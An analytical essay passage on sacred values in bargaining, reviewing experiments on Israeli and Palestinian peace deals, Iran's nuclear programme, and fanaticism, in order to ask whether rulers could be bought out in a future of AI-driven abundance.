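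In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they preferred him to take his time. A ruler who asks for a week to consider a billion-dollar offer may therefore lose standing with his followers even if he then refuses it.

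Tetlock doubts that sacred values are as absolute as people claim. In *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), he reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once it is presented as routine or as a tragic choice. Many supposedly sacred values would then be "pseudosacred", and people would give them up when keeping them required too great a sacrifice or the reward for compromise became large enough. If that is right, a sufficiently large and tactfully worded offer would buy out a believer.

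### Six peace deals

Most of the early experiments used American students and invented dilemmas. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people living in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the armed Islamist movements Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

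All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists who would never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to their former homes in what is now Israel. Over 80% of the refugees were absolutists about that right.

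Each survey tested two deals, and the researchers randomly gave a third of the participants each version. The basic version asked only for the concession, usually in return for a two-state peace. Another version added a material benefit. In the remaining version, the other side gave up or acknowledged something sacred, which brought no material gain:

| Participants | Concession asked of their side | Material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
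|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
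| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as historically legitimate, without admitting refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
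| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The researchers then measured participants' anger and disgust at the deal. They also asked participants how much they expected their own people to support violent opposition to it, and asked refugees whether they felt joy when they heard of a suicide attack.

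The material benefit made the non-absolutists less angry and less inclined to expect violence, as an economist would predict, but it had the opposite effect on the absolutists. This split appeared in every experiment with students and settlers, with one-tailed p-values below 0.0065 for violence and below 0.0025 for anger. One-tailed tests look for a difference only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. The absolutist refugees reacted in the same way as the other absolutists. Promises of safety failed as cash did, so the problem was not just a distaste for money.

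The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among students, an Israeli concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half (an odds ratio of 0.52), which would lower a 16% rate to about 9%. Among settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter, and among refugees an Israeli one cut the odds of joy at a suicide attack by nearly half. The concessions did not make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal. They seem to have worked by offering participants something they valued other than money, without solving the commitment problem.

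These effects are large, but they come from fairly small groups. Of the 601 settlers, 46% were classed as absolutists, so about 92 absolutists read each version. The effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' average support for violence also fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

### Iran's nuclear programme

An advanced AI programme would lack the centuries of attachment that people have to land and holy cities, so it is useful to know whether people can come to hold a new technology sacred.

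Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked 72 young, educated Iranians about giving up Iran's nuclear programme. According to the blog Irtiqa (2010), 22% thought giving it up definitely needed to happen, 15% did not object, 52% would accept it only if the benefits were great enough, and 11% rejected it whatever the benefits. People who held the programme sacred disapproved more of deals that included money. But that 11% was only eight people, so this result needed testing on a much larger sample.

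Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) ran that test with nearly 2,000 Iranians in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. A small minority treated nuclear energy as sacred, and both economic rewards and economic penalties made them angrier. The pattern did not hold for nuclear weapons. Atran acknowledges, in an extract reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), that most Iranians did not consider the programme sacred. He adds that the same backfire occurred with values that were not originally religious, including Iran's right to nuclear capability, as with Jerusalem or Islamic law.

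A government could presumably teach its citizens to see an AI programme in this way, as a national right that foreigners want to buy. That might strengthen its bargaining position, because it could truthfully say that its public would not accept a sale. But the same public opposition might later prevent the government from selling when it wanted to.

In July 2015 Iran's government did give up part of its nuclear programme, accepting strict limits on enriching uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. It went on enriching on a smaller scale, so it could tell its supporters that it had defended the country's right to the technology. The minority who held the programme sacred evidently could not block the deal. The terms resemble Colombia's, in that the state received material benefits without renouncing the principle. The United States withdrew from the agreement three years later, which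 shows that finding terms the other side will accept does not ensure that the promised benefits will last.

### What political leaders told the researchers

In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) put similar offers to people nearer to power. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy leader of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and grew angry when the interviewers added substantial American aid to the offer. He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for 1948, but called it only a beginning, because the refugees had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was open to a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders if every Palestinian faction recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He also wanted changes to Palestinian textbooks, and border adjustments to keep Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired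 missiles.

The symbolic concession got each man talking, and he then asked for material things. This suggests that a buyout with money or land may become acceptable once the other side has shown respect. The order probably matters, because without an earlier apology, aid can look like a bribe instead of compensation.

By contrast, Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Islamic Jihad, told Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod in a 2009 interview that he would never accept the existence of Israel. *What Sustains Wars*, a review published in 2025, reproduces the interview.

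All of these leaders had reasons to sound firm. A leader who tells foreign academics that his cause is not for sale pleases his supporters and raises his price, which is the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described. The same incentive applies to the softer answers, because a leader can hint that an apology might make compromise possible without giving anything up until somebody apologises.

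### Replications and counter-evidence

Atran and Ginges report the backfire effect in studies from Palestine, Israel, Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan, according to The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*. But overlapping groups of collaborators did nearly all of this work, and no independent team seems to have repeated the peace-deal experiments on a comparable scale as of October 2026.

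A different method gives a more hopeful picture of the same conflict. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. They generally valued deals with practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites and prisoner releases, more than deals built around a Palestinian state with more territory. One popular component, the recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, was symbolic.

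This shows that a public containing many absolutists may still want to trade, but it does not refute the backfire effect, because a deal can have support on average even if a large minority hates it. The public's willingness to trade could be enough in a democracy, but for a buyout it matters much more whether the ruler is an absolutist.

Brain scans add only limited evidence here. When supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani armed group, decided whether they would fight and die for various values, a brain region involved in deliberate control was less active for the sacred ones. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* interprets this as a sign that such choices depend less on weighing costs and benefits. But the region could also be less active because the supporters had made up their minds long ago, possibly after weighing costs and benefits.

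The 2026 review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* does not extend findings about sacred values to religious or ideological commitments in general. The same caution seems right for rulers. A communist leader may hold the party's rule sacred but treat the size of the steel industry as negotiable, so knowing that he is ideological is not enough to predict which offers will insult him.

### From survey answers to rulers' choices

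The participants in these studies judged imaginary deals that they had no power to accept or reject, so expressing anger had no consequences for them. Tetlock's theory implies that people express outrage partly to protect their reputations. Even sincere outrage often doesn't lead to action, and Ginges and Atran note that sacred causes usually move only a small segment of a population to violence. A ruler, by contrast, decides whether the deal happens, and refusing it may get him killed.

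People may also refuse less firmly when every available choice is bad. In six experiments with 2,152 participants, other psychologists found that people strongly prefer to do no harm when they can. When some harm was unavoidable, many became willing to do more of it for a larger benefit. A ruler close to defeat will lose part of what he holds sacred whatever he decides, so the choice starts to look tragic instead of taboo. Nobody has tested this on rulers, but it fits the FARC's willingness to settle after years of losses.

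The payments were tiny compared with what abundance might offer. A billion dollars a year came to about $140 for each Israeli, and the United States was already giving Israel more than $2 billion a year in military aid. One per cent of a world economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times the world's current output. The absolutists said that no benefit would be great enough, but people who say this have rarely had to consider a benefit that large.

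The closest thing to a test with real money is *The price of your soul* (2012), a study by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and his colleagues, which used very small sums. Participants could earn up to $100 an item by signing a statement that contradicted a view they had expressed, or could keep that view out of the auction. Most answers either sold for a dollar or were not for sale at any price on offer. Berns's team thinks a higher ceiling would have changed little, because fewer and fewer people named prices as the sums approached $100. That is a reasonable guess about $200, but the trend is very weak evidence about $200 million. Signing also did not commit participants to act on the statement.

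Wealth might do more for a believer if the payers spent it on his cause. Future wealth could build any number of temples and settle whole planets under religious law, but it could not make a second Jerusalem. Believers whose doctrine is tied to one place or one people are much harder to satisfy with distant galaxies.

A ruler who would take the money may have followers who would not. If half his officers are absolutists, he could lose their loyalty when they hear of the offer, so he has to reject it publicly and perhaps sincerely fears accepting it. Secrecy would help, but news of Britain's supposed billion-pound loan to Germany reached the newspapers within two days. An offer that the recipient could defend in public is safer, and a symbolic concession is usually easier to defend than a bank transfer.

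### Why fanatics make poor trading partners

Some writers on long-term risk think the difficulty goes well beyond wounded pride. They describe an ideological fanatic as someone who is completely certain of his doctrine, sees the world as a struggle between good and evil people, and will use any amount of violence to win. They give several reasons why deals with such a person tend to fail.

A ruler who thinks his doctrine might be mistaken has some reason to leave room for others, in case they are right. A fanatic lacks that reason because he is certain they are wrong, and he may treat compromise itself as betrayal. He is also likely to overrate his chances of winning, because he believes that God or history is on his side. Islamic State went to war in 2014 with a budget of perhaps $2 billion against a coalition that included the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its armed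 forces. This overconfidence inflates p in the acceptance condition, so the fanatic would demand a larger guaranteed share even if he is willing to trade.

A power-holder's aims may also be incompatible with anyone else's. No arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. Many fundamentalists object to how other people pray, dress, marry or make music, so they suffer a loss even from what people do outside their own territory.

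Moral desires also tend to grow with the resources available. A selfish person has no use for a star he will never visit, but someone who wants every star to serve his doctrine gets only about a hundredth of what he wants from a hundredth of the universe. (Many kinder moralities have the same feature. A person who wants as much happiness as possible also has a use for every star.)

Fanatics may find it easier to make believable threats than believable promises. People believe a fanatic who threatens to kill unbelievers, because fanatics have done it, but they doubt his offer of friendship to people he calls evil. In 1939 Finland refused Soviet demands for territory partly because it could not trust Stalin to stop there.

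This last difficulty matters less for a full buyout than for a division of the world. A ruler who hands over his weapons can do little to break his word afterward, so the payers need to trust him only until the handover. If he keeps an army and half the planet, they have to trust him permanently. The rule may also have exceptions. A believer whose religion treats oaths as binding might be a safer partner than an opportunist, if the religion extends that obligation to outsiders.

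The same writers expect that many fanatics would refuse an AI's help in working out what they would want if they knew more and thought longer, because they want their beliefs vindicated and would prefer an AI that reshaped the world to match. Fanatics who regard doubt as a sin will not see reflection as an improvement.

### Conquerors without a doctrine

Critics in the online discussion of this account object that it blames ideology too much. The account counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800, though it says no single factor fully explains any of them. Starting in 1800 leaves out the Mongol conquests and much of European colonialism, which one critic regards as the worst atrocities in history. He compares ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without the rider. He attributes the atrocities to an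 imbalance of power, and his remedy is to spread power widely enough that nobody can conquer.

The defenders reply that lopsided power often leads to quick submission rather than long wars, and that the years of American dominance after 1990 were fairly peaceful. They also cite scholars who think that Genghis Khan came to believe heaven had granted him the world. The critic finds this weak because the early Mongol empire tolerated many religions.

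The disagreement matters less for buyouts than it seems to, because the defenders concede that a pure conqueror is open to trade. The Mongols, for example, often spared cities that submitted and paid tribute. Such a conqueror demands a lot, but he will accept material wealth.

Another critic warns that people who consider themselves reasonable also hold doctrines they regard as universal, and may see fanaticism only in their enemies. The warning applies to sacred values. Most citizens of a democracy would be insulted by an offer to buy their right to vote, and doubling the offer would not help. The payers in a buyout will have such limits too, and a symbolic concession may require them to cross one. In the experiments, Israel had to give up a right that many Israelis hold sacred to calm the Palestinians.

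### Refusing any trade and wanting everything

A ruler who rejects a generous offer may want a higher price, or he may be unwilling to sell at all. The acceptance condition distinguishes the two cases by counting defeat as zero. A ruler who thinks selling his cause is worse than dying for it values a paid settlement below zero, so no share will satisfy him, even if he has no chance of winning. Shallah talked as though he held this view.

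The price of buying off a ruler with linear preferences falls steadily as he becomes less likely to win, whereas the ruler who refuses any trade would simply lose.

Hatred of other people's way of life does not necessarily move a ruler from the second group to the first. Suppose he gains 1 from each unit of resources he controls and loses k from each unit in other hands. A certain share s is worth

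s − k × (1 − s)

to him, and a fight that he wins with probability p is worth on average

p − k × (1 − p)

He prefers the share whenever s is larger than p, whatever k is. The unbelievers outside his territory make the deal worse for him, but they make defeat worse still, because they would then control everything. So a bargain is possible despite incompatible aims, as long as he minds a few unbelievers less than many. If one surviving unbeliever offends him as much as a billion, then 99% of the world is hardly better to him than nothing, and he will fight at almost any odds.

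Payers can do a lot of damage by mistaking one kind of ruler for the other. If they keep raising a cash offer to a ruler who finds it insulting, they strengthen his resolve and probably convince him that they are afraid. If they treat a hard bargainer as a fanatic, they may fight a war that a larger share would have prevented.

One way to tell whether a ruler holds a sacred value or only wants more resources is to first offer recognition or an apology, without money. A ruler who only wants resources should find this nearly worthless and ask for something more. One with a sacred value may soften, as the absolutists did in the surveys, and then discuss material terms he would have rejected before. But a bargainer who knows the research could feign devotion, accept the apology, and then ask for money as well.
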